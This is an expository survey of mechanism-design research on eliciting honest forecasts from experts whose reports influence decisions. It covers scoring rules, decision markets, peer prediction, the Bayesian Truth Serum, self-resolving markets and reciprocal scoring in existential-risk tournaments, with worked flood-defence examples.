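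## Can a scoring rule keep an expert honest when the forecast decides what is done?

A scoring rule can reward lying even when everyone will see the outcome within a year. The proof that honesty earns the best expected score under Brier's rule assumes that the expert's report doesn't affect what happens. When a decision-maker acts on the report, the report determines which outcome people see. An expert may then expect a better score from misleading the decision-maker, even if the expert doesn't care what is decided.

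### Predictable failure scores better than uncertain success

Suppose a council can build one of two flood defences. Its engineer thinks design A has a 10% chance of working and design B a 60% chance. The council will build whichever design she says is more likely to work, wait to see whether it works, and pay her 1 minus the squared error of her forecast for that design.

If she reports honestly, the council builds B, and her expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If she reports B as 5%, the council builds A, for which she honestly reported 10%, and her expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

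The engineer lies because A's failure is easier to predict than B's success, not because she has anything against B. She isn't penalized for the lie because nobody will build B and find out. The council ends up with a 10% chance of success instead of 60%.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker chooses by a fixed rule, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly better than lying.

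The problem also affects decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker picks one, and bets on the others are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between investing in solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her for improving on the previous forecast. If she corrects only the solar figure, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change that forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she can expect to profit from her correction.

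### Choosing the worse option on purpose

Chen and colleagues show that the expert again has an incentive to be honest if every option has some chance of being chosen and the decision-maker divides the score by the chosen option's probability. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions are worth correspondingly more.

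Suppose the council builds the higher-rated design with a probability of 99% and the other with a probability of 1%. An honest engineer's expected score is

0.99 × (0.76 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.91 / 0.01) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.

The chances cancel out, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice. Reporting B as 5% now lowers her expected score by 0.55², or about 0.30.

But the payments are very uneven. If each unit of her score is worth £1,000, the council pays her about £850 if it builds B and B works, or £650 if B fails. If it builds A, it multiplies her score by 100 and pays £19,000 if A works or £99,000 if A fails. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that would pass the organiser's risk to a third party, but the expert would still face a lottery. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026)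 notes that the classic theory assumes experts are indifferent to risk. Under the logarithmic rule, a risk-averse expert with a credence of 3% who would report 3.1% at ordinary stakes would report about 15% if the payments were a hundred times larger.

Randomising is hard to accept when one of the options is to go without protection from a catastrophe. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people. Leaving it out with a probability of only one in a million would kill 800 people on average, and the council would have to multiply the expert's score by a million whenever it left the safeguard out. The expert also might not believe the promise to randomise, because a decision-maker who has just learned that an option is terrible has a strong reason to ignore the random draw. Chen and colleagues concede that the commitment is "possibly noncredible". If the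 expert expects the decision-maker to break it, the expert again has the original reason to lie.

Sometimes the council can avoid the problem by asking the expert to forecast something it will observe no matter what it builds, such as how high the river will rise. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such proxies as a remedy. They help only if the council can work out the best decision from them, and the river's height doesn't show which design would have held.

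### Selling the expert a share of the result

Chen and colleagues propose instead asking the expert for a recommendation and paying her a share of the decision-maker's result. An engineer who will receive 1% of whatever the town saves wants it to save as much as possible, so she recommends B, and the council can simply follow her advice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* how the council can also learn what she expects B to achieve. Suppose it offers her 100 shares, each of which pays £1 if the chosen design works. The first costs 1p, the second 2p, and so on. If she recommends B, she will buy 60 shares, because the next would cost more than the 60p it is worth to her. She pays £18.30 for shares worth £36 to her, an expected profit of £17.70. If she recommended A, she would buy 10 shares and expect a profit of only 45p. She therefore recommends B, and the number of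 shares she buys reveals her credence.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) generalizes a closely related rule that Othman and Sandholm had found. An expert who reports a probability of r for the chosen option receives 2r − r² if it succeeds and pays r² if it fails. If her credence is p, her expected payment is p² − (r − p)², as with the advance payment described earlier. She therefore does best by reporting p for the chosen option, and she wants the option with the highest p to be chosen. The engineer expects 0.36 from B and at most 0.01 from A. She could still misstate the rejected option's chance of success, as long as the chance she stated remained the lower of the two.

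This is Brier's rule with a bonus of one unit for success. A smaller bonus might not be enough. If the bonus were half a unit, the engineer would rather recommend a design certain to fail than one with a 40% chance of working.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that a payment that never encourages bad advice can give experts a strict incentive to reveal only which option they recommend and its expected value. Suppose the recommended defence leaves either a 10% chance of losing 10 or a 1% chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, so the expert has no reason to tell the council which it is, even though a council worried about catastrophe would want to know. But if the council also paid for accuracy on that point, the expert might recommend whichever defence had the more predictable results.

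Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find that a suitably scaled accuracy bonus can be added to the expert's share. A bonus of fixed size could still lead the expert to favour the slightly worse of two nearly equal options, but the decision-maker loses little from this if the bonus is small compared with the share.

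When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer's results imply that the council must not let anyone bet against the project, since an expert who profits if the project fails has a reason to recommend it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes paying each expert their own score minus a rival's. Suppose two engineers know the same facts about A and B, and the council averages their forecasts. If one reports 5% for B while the other honestly reports 60%, the average is still above A's 10%, so the council builds B and the liar scores lower than her rival. Even if she could get A built, both engineers would score 0.91 and the difference would be zero. But an engineer who knew more about A than her rival did would again have a reason to get A built.

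The paper also describes a version that strictly rewards honesty about every option. If the experts disagree about any options, the council chooses one of those. In equilibrium the experts agree, and the council chooses the best option. In practice, a small honest disagreement about a terrible option could lead the council to choose it.

### Paying an expert not to care

Getting the defences built was worth £200 to the flood adviser in the opening example, who could achieve it by reporting just over 5% instead of 3%. Boutilier would keep the scoring rule but deduct £200 from the adviser's pay whenever the council builds. The adviser then gains nothing overall from the decision, so only the penalty for inaccuracy influences the report. The council can keep its threshold secret, provided it promises to deduct whatever its eventual decision is worth to the adviser.

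An adviser who expects the council to build anyway may prefer to say nothing and keep the £200. To prevent this, the council has to pay the adviser enough to leave them no worse off than under the decision they like best. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing advisers whose stakes are small or whose interests are close to the decision-maker's.

The council also has to know the adviser's stake. Boutilier proves that if it knows each of the adviser's benefits to within δ, the adviser can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the council always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Even a small error can matter when the probabilities are low. Suppose the council deducts £200 but the true stake is £225. At £1,000 per unit of penalty, moving the report from 3% to just over 5% costs the adviser 40p and gains them £25. Preventing this would take £62,500 per unit,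 which is far less than the £500,000 needed without compensation but still a lot to charge an adviser. Boutilier suggests making the penalty steep only around the threshold, where a lie can change the decision.

Compensation makes most sense when an expert's interest in the decision is commercial. An adviser who wants the defences built to protect people downstream may care about the decision however much they are paid.

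### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also change the probability of the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecast that pulls the probability towards itself, as when a prediction of inflation leads people to buy early, which pushes up prices. If the original probability is p and the report is r, the new probability is αr + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecast's influence. If the expert reports p, the probability stays at p and the report is correct.

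But under Brier's rule, the expert does better by pushing the event towards certainty. When α is below a half, the best report is

p − α(1 − 2p) / (2 − 4α),

or zero if this is negative. (This is for a p below a half; above a half, the expert exaggerates upwards.) Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing and α is a quarter. The expert reports 20%, which calms depositors and lowers the chance of failure to 27.5%. For rare events the distortion can be total. Even if α is only a tenth, the expert reports zero for any risk below about 5.6%.

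Chan considers audits as a remedy. An expected fine of k(r − p)² for a misreport adds 2k to the denominator of the formula, so the distortion shrinks but never disappears. If the expert receives a fixed fee, the fine is the only thing their report affects, so they do best by reporting honestly. Chan admits that such an audit requires some knowledge of the true probability. An auditor could instead look for the expert's credence in emails or internal documents, as a bank's regulator might, but this works only if the expert wrote it down.

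In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which a newspaper could honestly put the chance of a bank run at 10%, 60% or 90%, because readers' reactions would make any of these figures correct. Under Brier's rule, however, the newspaper would get its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which would make a run about 95% likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast's influence is limited, special scoring rules can bring reports on yes-or-no questions as close to honesty as desired, but that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

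A warning may instead prevent the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that imposes social distancing if and only if forecasters give more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and one always occurs without it, no single probability can be correct. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving one probability with distancing and another without it, much as the IPCC projects temperatures for different levels of emissions. But the government will then see the outcome of only one option, which brings back the problem of A and B.

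### Several experts with stakes

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) ask how much a panel can distort a decision when every member has a stake in it. In their example, a city spends on flood barriers in proportion to the panel's average reported risk. One member has ties to a construction company and wants more spending, while another owns property that a barrier would devalue.

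A simple payment scheme shows why some distortion always remains. Suppose the city divides a budget of β equally among n experts and pays them by Brier's rule, so that misreporting by d costs an expert (β/n)d². An expert who gains C for every pound the city spends receives Cℓd/n from the same lie. The best lie is

d = Cℓ / 2β,

which is zero only if C is. If every expert tells their best lie, the city's spending changes by ℓ²/(2βn) times the sum of their stakes.

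Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can eliminate the distortion for every set of beliefs. Their lower limit on the distortion is inversely proportional to the budget and to the number of experts, and it rises with the square of ℓ, which measures how strongly the city responds to the forecasts. Doubling the budget halves this limit, and halving the city's responsiveness cuts it to a quarter. A sharp threshold, like the 5% rule in the flood example, is especially vulnerable to misreporting.

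The benefit of adding experts depends on their combined stake staying fixed. If every newcomer wants more barriers as much as the existing members do, the total stake grows as fast as the panel and the distortion stays the same. The city gains only from newcomers who are less biased or biased the other way.

Bribes are easier to counter than experts' personal stakes in the decision. A company that bribes experts has to compensate them for the payments they lose by lying, so a large but finite budget for those payments can make bribery unprofitable.

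### Honest ranges

Experts on unfamiliar risks may not have a single credence. They may prefer to give a range, such as "between 1% and 10%", and ideally the payment wouldn't push them into false precision. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that no scoring rule strictly rewards an honest range if the expert doesn't know how the decision-maker will use it. A report's expected score depends on which probability in the range is used to calculate it, so one report may have the higher expected score at 1% and another at 10%.

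The decision-maker can help by announcing how it will reduce a range to a single number. If the expert reports "1% to 10%" and the threshold for action is 5%, a council that uses the midpoint (5.5%) or the upper end will act, and one that uses the lower end will not. But announcing a rule gives the expert no reason to report the whole range. If the council always uses the midpoint, "5.5%" has the same effect as "1% to 10%". If it always uses the upper end, an expert who wants action could raise that end and present the wider range as humility.

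Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker choose a point in the range at random after receiving the report, act on it, and pay the expert a share of the result. Any point might be chosen, so the expert wants both ends to be right. The scheme requires each probability to call for a different action. The height of a wall might meet this condition, but the choice of whether to build one does not, because "6% to 10%" and "7% to 9%" would both lead the council to build. The scheme also assumes that the expert has no other stake in the decision.

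### What catastrophe advice lacks

Almost all these methods require someone to observe the outcome and pay the expert accordingly, which is often impossible for warnings of catastrophe. Shares work better than most because, like the advance payment described earlier, they require no settlement after a disaster. But an expert on a global catastrophe already has a large personal stake in preventing it, so a few extra shares may change little. Each method also has other requirements that warnings of catastrophe rarely meet.

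| Method | What it needs besides an observed outcome |
|---|---|
| Randomising the decision | A decision-maker who will sometimes go without protection, and can afford the payments |
| Selling shares | A measure of the result that covers everything the decision-maker cares about |
| Compensating for a stake | A close estimate of the stake, and an expert whose concern has a price |
| Scoring experts against each other | Rivals who are equally well informed about every option |
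| A fixed fee with audits | Evidence of the expert's credence (but no outcome) |
| Paying a panel with stakes | A budget that is large compared with those stakes, and a decision that changes gradually with the reports |
| Resolving ranges at random | A different best action for each probability |

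## Can experts be rewarded for honesty by comparing their answers?

A decision-maker who will never see the outcome can still pay experts according to how their answers compare with one another's. Researchers call this elicitation without verification. It relies on the experts' evidence having a common cause. If a dam is unsafe, most of the engineers who inspect it will see signs of that, so one engineer's honest answer helps to predict another's. The decision-maker can pay as soon as the answers are in, even if the question is about a catastrophe that the people involved might not survive.

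### Paying for prediction instead of agreement

The simplest method is to pay experts when their answers match, but this discourages them from saying anything unusual. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture and score if their labels agree. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does best to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Rare dangers cause the same problem. Suppose a council asks engineers whether their evidence about a dam is alarming or reassuring. Everyone initially thinks the dam is 10% likely to be unsafe, and each engineer's reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time. An engineer with an alarming reading then thinks the dam is 31% likely to be unsafe, and that a colleague is 38% likely to have an alarming reading too. If the council pays for agreement, this engineer will say "reassuring", which has a 62% chance of matching.

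Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a method called peer prediction that avoids this. An engineer with a reassuring reading thinks a colleague is only 22% likely to have an alarming one. The council therefore converts each engineer's answer into a forecast of the chance that the colleague will say "alarming", which is 38% if the engineer says "alarming" and 22% if the engineer says "reassuring". It scores this forecast against the colleague's answer using Brier's rule. If the colleague is honest, the engineer does best by being honest too, since a lie adds about 0.028 to the expected penalty.

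But the engineers can do better by all saying "reassuring" whatever they have seen. Each answer then counts as a 22% forecast that a colleague will raise the alarm, which never happens, so the penalty is about 0.047. Honest engineers face an average penalty of 0.187, because their colleagues' answers are harder to predict. No engineer gains by being the only one to raise the alarm, so universal reassurance is an equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) reports that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest reward in peer prediction.

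Later methods reward honesty at least as much as any other equilibrium, usually by asking each person several questions. Lehmann points out that even these methods can't distinguish a panel that answers honestly from one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Peer prediction also requires the council to know what the engineers believed beforehand and how they would interpret each reading. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) removed that requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. An answer's score is

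ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ geometric mean of the shares they predicted).

Suppose experts are asked whether the risk of a flood is above or below 5%. If 30% answer "above 5%" and the geometric mean of their predictions for that share was 20%, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If every expert predicted 20%, "below 5%" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. An answer scores well if it is more common than the panel expected, even if only a minority gave it.

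Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why this should favour honesty. People who have exaggerated their tax deductions tend to think the practice is more common than other people do. They should therefore expect other people's guesses to make the average prediction too low, and their own honest answer to be surprisingly common. The same reasoning applies to people who have never exaggerated. In the dam example, with a large and honest panel, an engineer with an alarming reading expects a score of 0.13 for admitting it and −0.31 for hiding it.

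Prelec's theorem assumes that the experts start with the same beliefs, that experts with the same answer make the same predictions, and that the panel is so large that no individual noticeably affects the shares. It also assumes that the other experts are honest. Later versions work with as few as two or three people, but the assumption that experts start with the same beliefs is harder to defend for a disputed catastrophe. Lehmann notes that published data often show respondents starting from very different beliefs.

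When the assumptions fail, the scores can be absurd. Lehmann discusses a 2019 survey of energy experts in which a forecast that oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, would have scored well, but a forecast of 26–50% would have scored negatively. An expert who believed that prices would rise by 40% would have scored higher by naming either of the other ranges.

### A market that ends at random

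The truth serum leaves the decision-maker to combine the answers. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that produces a single forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from q₀ to q earns

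r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

A trader who moves the forecast from 5% to 10%, for example, earns 0.036 if the final forecast is 12% and loses 0.024 if it is 4%. The last few traders receive a flat fee.

Traders in this market are trying to predict the final forecast rather than the truth. The two could differ because the final trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and might have been misled by them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks as later traders add independent evidence. If each trader's reading is right 80% of the time, then by their formula 21 later traders are enough to ensure that the final forecast a trader expects is within one percentage point of that trader's credence, whatever the trader reports. The last few traders have too few traders after them for this to work, so they have to be paid differently.

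The guarantee requires the experts' evidence to be independent given the truth. Experts on a possible catastrophe have often read the same few papers, so the twenty-first expert may add little to the first. The market avoids one weakness of peer prediction, because traders who all repeat the opening forecast earn nothing. But if they agreed to raise the forecast in steps from 5% to 50%, whatever they believed, they would earn money on every step.

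Lehmann reviews two experiments on simpler self-resolving markets. In one, the markets predicted the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as an ordinary prediction market, but so few participants passed a comprehension check that many may not have known which kind of market they were in. In the other, which had only 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

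### Paying for evidence

A trader who moves a forecast from 5% to 10% doesn't have to explain why. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026) proposes paying people for their evidence as well as their beliefs. Its market uses a logarithmic scoring rule but multiplies the scores by a number that falls as good evidence accumulates. Someone who submits useful evidence therefore gains even if they leave the forecast unchanged.

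The gain is largest when the market is most uncertain. If evidence lowers the multiplier from £100 to £90, the person who submits it expects to earn £6.93 when the forecast is 50%, but only £1.99 when it is 5%. The market would therefore pay least for evidence about dangers that most people think unlikely.

If nobody will observe the outcome, the market can close once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence. It then picks a winner at random, with better odds for alternatives that more of the evidence supports. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it makes the result less decisive. Counting evidence suits Hossain and colleagues' main example, comparing AI models on test questions that each model gets right or wrong. But evidence that an ice sheet will collapse doesn't come in equal units, and counting documents would favour whichever side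 had written more.

False, irrelevant or repeated evidence also has to be rejected. Hossain and colleagues use an AI model for this and let traders stake money on challenging its decisions. They describe verification as the most pressing unsolved problem.

### What the experiments tested

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction in *Trick or Treat*. Players repeatedly received one of two signals and chose which one to report, knowing what each combination of reports would pay. They quickly coordinated on false reports that paid better than honest ones. A comparison group that received a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann cautions that the game was unusually easy to exploit, and that honesty took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. A flat fee may not be enough to motivate an expert who has to spend a week studying a dam.

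The truth serum has done better in experiments, but many of them did not test how people respond to the formula itself. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were made up. They told some participants that a scoring method "recently invented by an MIT professor" rewarded honesty and that the best-scoring third would each receive $25, but they did not explain the formula.

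| Group | Share of invented items that people claimed to recognise |
|---|---|
| No special incentive | 20% |
| Told that honesty pays | 14% |
| Paid 10 cents for each item they recognised | 42% |
| Paid 10 cents an item and told that honesty pays | 14% |

The results are impressive, but participants saw no scores until the end, so they could respond only to the promise that honesty would pay. Weaver and Prelec also asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the arts. Support was 44% when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but people were told that honesty paid. A similar study by Barrage and Lee in 2010 found a smaller effect. On average, 40% voted to donate when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical with a promise to reward honesty.

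In 2017, Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. Telling participants that an algorithm could detect honesty reduced the exaggeration, and showing them their scores had little further effect. The truth serum formula could not actually detect honesty in these tasks, because one person's coin flip gives no information about another's.

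Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. But the promise that honesty earns the most may be false, because it holds only if the other respondents are honest and the theorem's assumptions are met. Respondents who find this out may stop trusting researchers. Experts seem especially likely to find out, and in Barrage and Lee's study the promise had no effect on experienced men.

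Some evidence suggests that the scores themselves matter. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 27 people received payments after each answer but no explanation and no request to be honest. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed fewer than a comparison group that wasn't paid for honesty. However, Weaver and Prelec had fixed the payments in advance using scores from an earlier, mostly honest group. The participants were learning which answers those fixed payments rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show that a group whose answers determined one another's pay would stay honest.

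Lehmann is more encouraged by a 2025 study of "peer betting", in which people bet on other people's answers. The researchers explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was best. Peer bettors worked harder to gather evidence than people paid a flat fee, though not as hard as people who bet on the true outcome. A closely related method had no effect in a separate study.

After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concludes that using them in science, policy or business "cannot be recommended" yet. The evidence is sparse, and most methods are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate. Lehmann also argues that researchers should compare the methods with simply asking people what they think, which usually works well.

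### When experts care about the decision

These methods generally assume that respondents care about their payment and not about what anyone does with their answers. This is a more basic problem for catastrophe advice, and better experiments would not remove it. Lehmann says that an adviser with political views would need a different kind of mechanism. Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to check evidence, but rejected it because it typically requires peers "to have no external incentives", and their checkers might also be traders.

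Payments may be able to deter a single expert with a stake from lying. Suppose getting flood defences built is worth £200 to one member of a large panel, whose answer has a 5% chance of changing the decision. Lying is then worth an expected £10 to them. If the experts' evidence is like the engineers' in the dam example, an expert who calls a reassuring reading alarming lowers their expected truth-serum score by 0.20. Paying slightly more than £50 a point would therefore deter the lie.

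A faction is much harder to deter. Suppose the council will build the defences if at least a quarter of a 100-member panel says the risk is above 5%. Twenty experts believe this, and everyone predicts that 20% will say so. Ten others believe the risk is below 5% but want the defences anyway, and they secretly agree to answer "above 5%". The share rises to 30%, so the council builds the defences.

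The truth serum also pays the ten for lying. Their answer was more common than the panel predicted, so it earns 0.41, as in the earlier example, while the experts who honestly answered "below 5%" score −0.13. If the ten had been honest, everybody would have scored zero. (The full method also scores predictions, but predicting 20% when the actual share is 30% lowers the score by only about 0.03.) A faction member who broke the agreement would score about −0.12, so the payment meant to reward honesty helps hold the faction together, and a larger payment would strengthen the agreement.

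Experts who all want the same policy could make exaggeration score better than honesty without coordinating, if each exaggerates independently. Weaver and Prelec found this pattern when they calculated truth-serum scores for the people paid 10 cents an item, whom they had told nothing about the serum. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average and denying it 0.08, because many people had exaggerated and the group had underestimated how many would.

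Other experts might anticipate the faction. If the whole panel predicted 30%, both answers would score zero and the ten would earn no bonus. But they would lose nothing by lying either, and they would still get the defences.

Weaver and Prelec argue that payments for honesty have to be larger when there are competing incentives. In their experiment, claiming to recognise everything would have earned a typical participant an extra $4.17, while the expected prize for honesty was $8.33. The larger payment worked among people who had no reason to coordinate, but it is less promising for specialists who meet at conferences and may care more about preventing a disaster than about any fee a council could offer.

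The council could make coordination harder by keeping the panel's membership secret, but in a small field the members could probably guess who else was on it. It could instead compare the experts' answers with those of well-informed people who have no stake in the decision, as some forecasting tournaments have tried to do with superforecasters. A faction can't move that benchmark without influencing the comparison group. But the experts then have a reason to predict what the outsiders will say and to leave out evidence the outsiders don't have.

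Checking a few answers against the truth may be more effective than any of these methods. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020) considers cases where trusted evaluators can check some answers, as when teaching assistants re-mark a few essays that students have graded. Participants are paid for agreeing with the evaluators on a random selection of answers, and a fixed amount otherwise. This gives stronger guarantees than many peer-prediction methods and needs fewer checks. If a council mixed questions about next month's water levels with questions about a catastrophic flood, however, the experts would know which kind it could check, and a faction could answer those honestly while misreporting the rest.

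## What have tournaments on existential risk shown about honest reporting?

Tournament organisers have tried to get honest probabilities of human extinction by scoring forecasts against other people's best estimates. But forecasters whose pay depends on what other people say may have a reason to report those people's views instead of their own.

### Putting an estimate in place of the outcome

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replaced the outcome in Brier's rule with an estimate, which they call a proxy. A forecaster who reports q pays (q − e)², where e is the proxy. If the forecaster expects the proxy to be m on average, the expected penalty is

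(q − m)² + the variance of e,

which is smallest when q = m. Honesty is therefore the best report only if the forecaster expects the proxy to match their own credence on average. The proxy can be wrong every time, as long as its errors cancel out.

Witkowski and colleagues made their proxy by averaging the forecasts and squaring the odds of the average. Averages tend to be too cautious when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and squaring the odds pushes them towards 0 or 1. They tested the proxy on 98 questions from a geopolitical tournament, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. When two forecasters were compared on 30 questions, the proxy identified the better one an estimated 73% of the time, against 82% for real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because it is less noisy. But the proxy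 scores were calculated afterwards, so the test shows that a proxy can rank forecasters but gives little evidence about whether it would keep them honest.

Paying people by this proxy would be dangerous for forecasts of rare disasters. If everyone on a panel has a credence of 3%, the proxy squares the odds of the average and gives 0.1%, so each member does best to report 0.1%. If they all do, the proxy falls to about 0.0001%, and the same incentive keeps pushing reports toward zero. Witkowski and colleagues were mainly interested in ranking forecasters, and they point out that an average needs no such adjustment when everybody has the same evidence.

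### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses a different proxy, the median forecast of another group of forecasters with excellent records. The organisers divide the forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If the other team is honest and well informed, a forecaster's best guess at that median should be close to their best guess at the truth.

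The other team might be lazy, however. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. All three writing 500 million is an equilibrium, but so is all three writing 100 million, or all three writing 0. If Anna did the modelling while the others did a quick search, she would give a better answer but nobody would win the prize.

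Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work, that the others know somebody does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. These assumptions rule out equilibria in which forecasters skip the work, because Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing it too.

The argument assumes that one dissenter can destroy the prize, but the version that Karger and colleagues recommend uses a median. If the other eleven members of Anna's team write 100 million, the median is 100 million whatever she writes, so most of the team has to be conscientious. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring them to contribute to team discussions and giving separate prizes for good reasoning. They would also keep team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on answers.

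A forecaster may also ignore evidence that the other team probably hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This is less reassuring about unusual judgments than about articles, because a team's median moves only if the evidence persuades much of the team.

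### The pull of the conventional answer

Even hard-working forecasters may lean towards the conventional view. In a second model from Karger and colleagues, forecasters care about both the truth and matching the average forecast, and they report honestly. But this model assumes that forecasters have only their own independent evidence and no public information, so each forecaster's own estimate is their best guide to what the others will say.

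Public information changes this. In the earlier growth example, public information pointed to 2%, an equally reliable private signal pointed to 6%, and the honest forecast was 4%. The forecaster knows that everyone else has seen the 2% but not the 6%, and so expects the average forecast to be below 4%. If r is the share of the forecaster's concern that goes to matching the others, and w is the honest weight on the private signal, the weight in equilibrium is

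(1 − r)w / (1 − rw).

If w is a half, a forecaster who cares equally about truth and matching gives the signal a weight of a third and reports 3.33%. A forecaster who cares nine times as much about matching as about truth reports 2.36%. A larger prize may make forecasters work harder, as Karger and colleagues intend, but it also increases r, the weight they put on matching. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward conformity even if everyone works hard, and the effect is largest for people whose evidence is unusual.

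### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in June 2021 with people from Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Their analysis covers 1,284 people, who answered ten forecasting questions about 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. The organisers told one group that accuracy wouldn't affect their pay. In a second group, they promised $100 to the five people whose answers came closest to the actual outcomes. They offered a third group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy.

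| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unscored group. On a second measure, based on people's whole range of estimates, the group scored against outcomes did slightly but significantly better (−0.61 versus −0.51).

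This is good evidence that scoring people against a credible proxy can motivate them as well as scoring them against the truth, but it doesn't test a panel whose members predict each other. The participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom they couldn't influence, so they couldn't coordinate on a low-effort answer. The instructions also told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and they presumably had no stake in the temperature in Sydney.

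The paper's other study is closer to real policy advice. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted American deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 policies such as a mask mandate. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year.

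The bonus rewarded agreement, and the teams had read many of the same models and news stories, so the correlation is weak evidence that they were right. For 2021, their median forecast was about 110,000 deaths without new policies, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The actual number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Later research supported their low ranking of a ban on large gatherings. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, although the order in the study was stricter than most real ones.

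Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters anonymously whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had, and seven (37%) said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their true beliefs by only 15% on average. As reasons, seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four said they had suspected the other team of bias. The researchers had chosen the forecasters for their skill, but some still misreported in the way the incentives encouraged.

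### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts about threats to humanity's survival. They called it a "silver standard" that researchers should treat warily because it is an imperfect substitute for outcomes. They also suggested asking forecasters separately about the event itself and about what other forecasters would say, which distinguishes a forecaster's credence from their guess about everyone else's.

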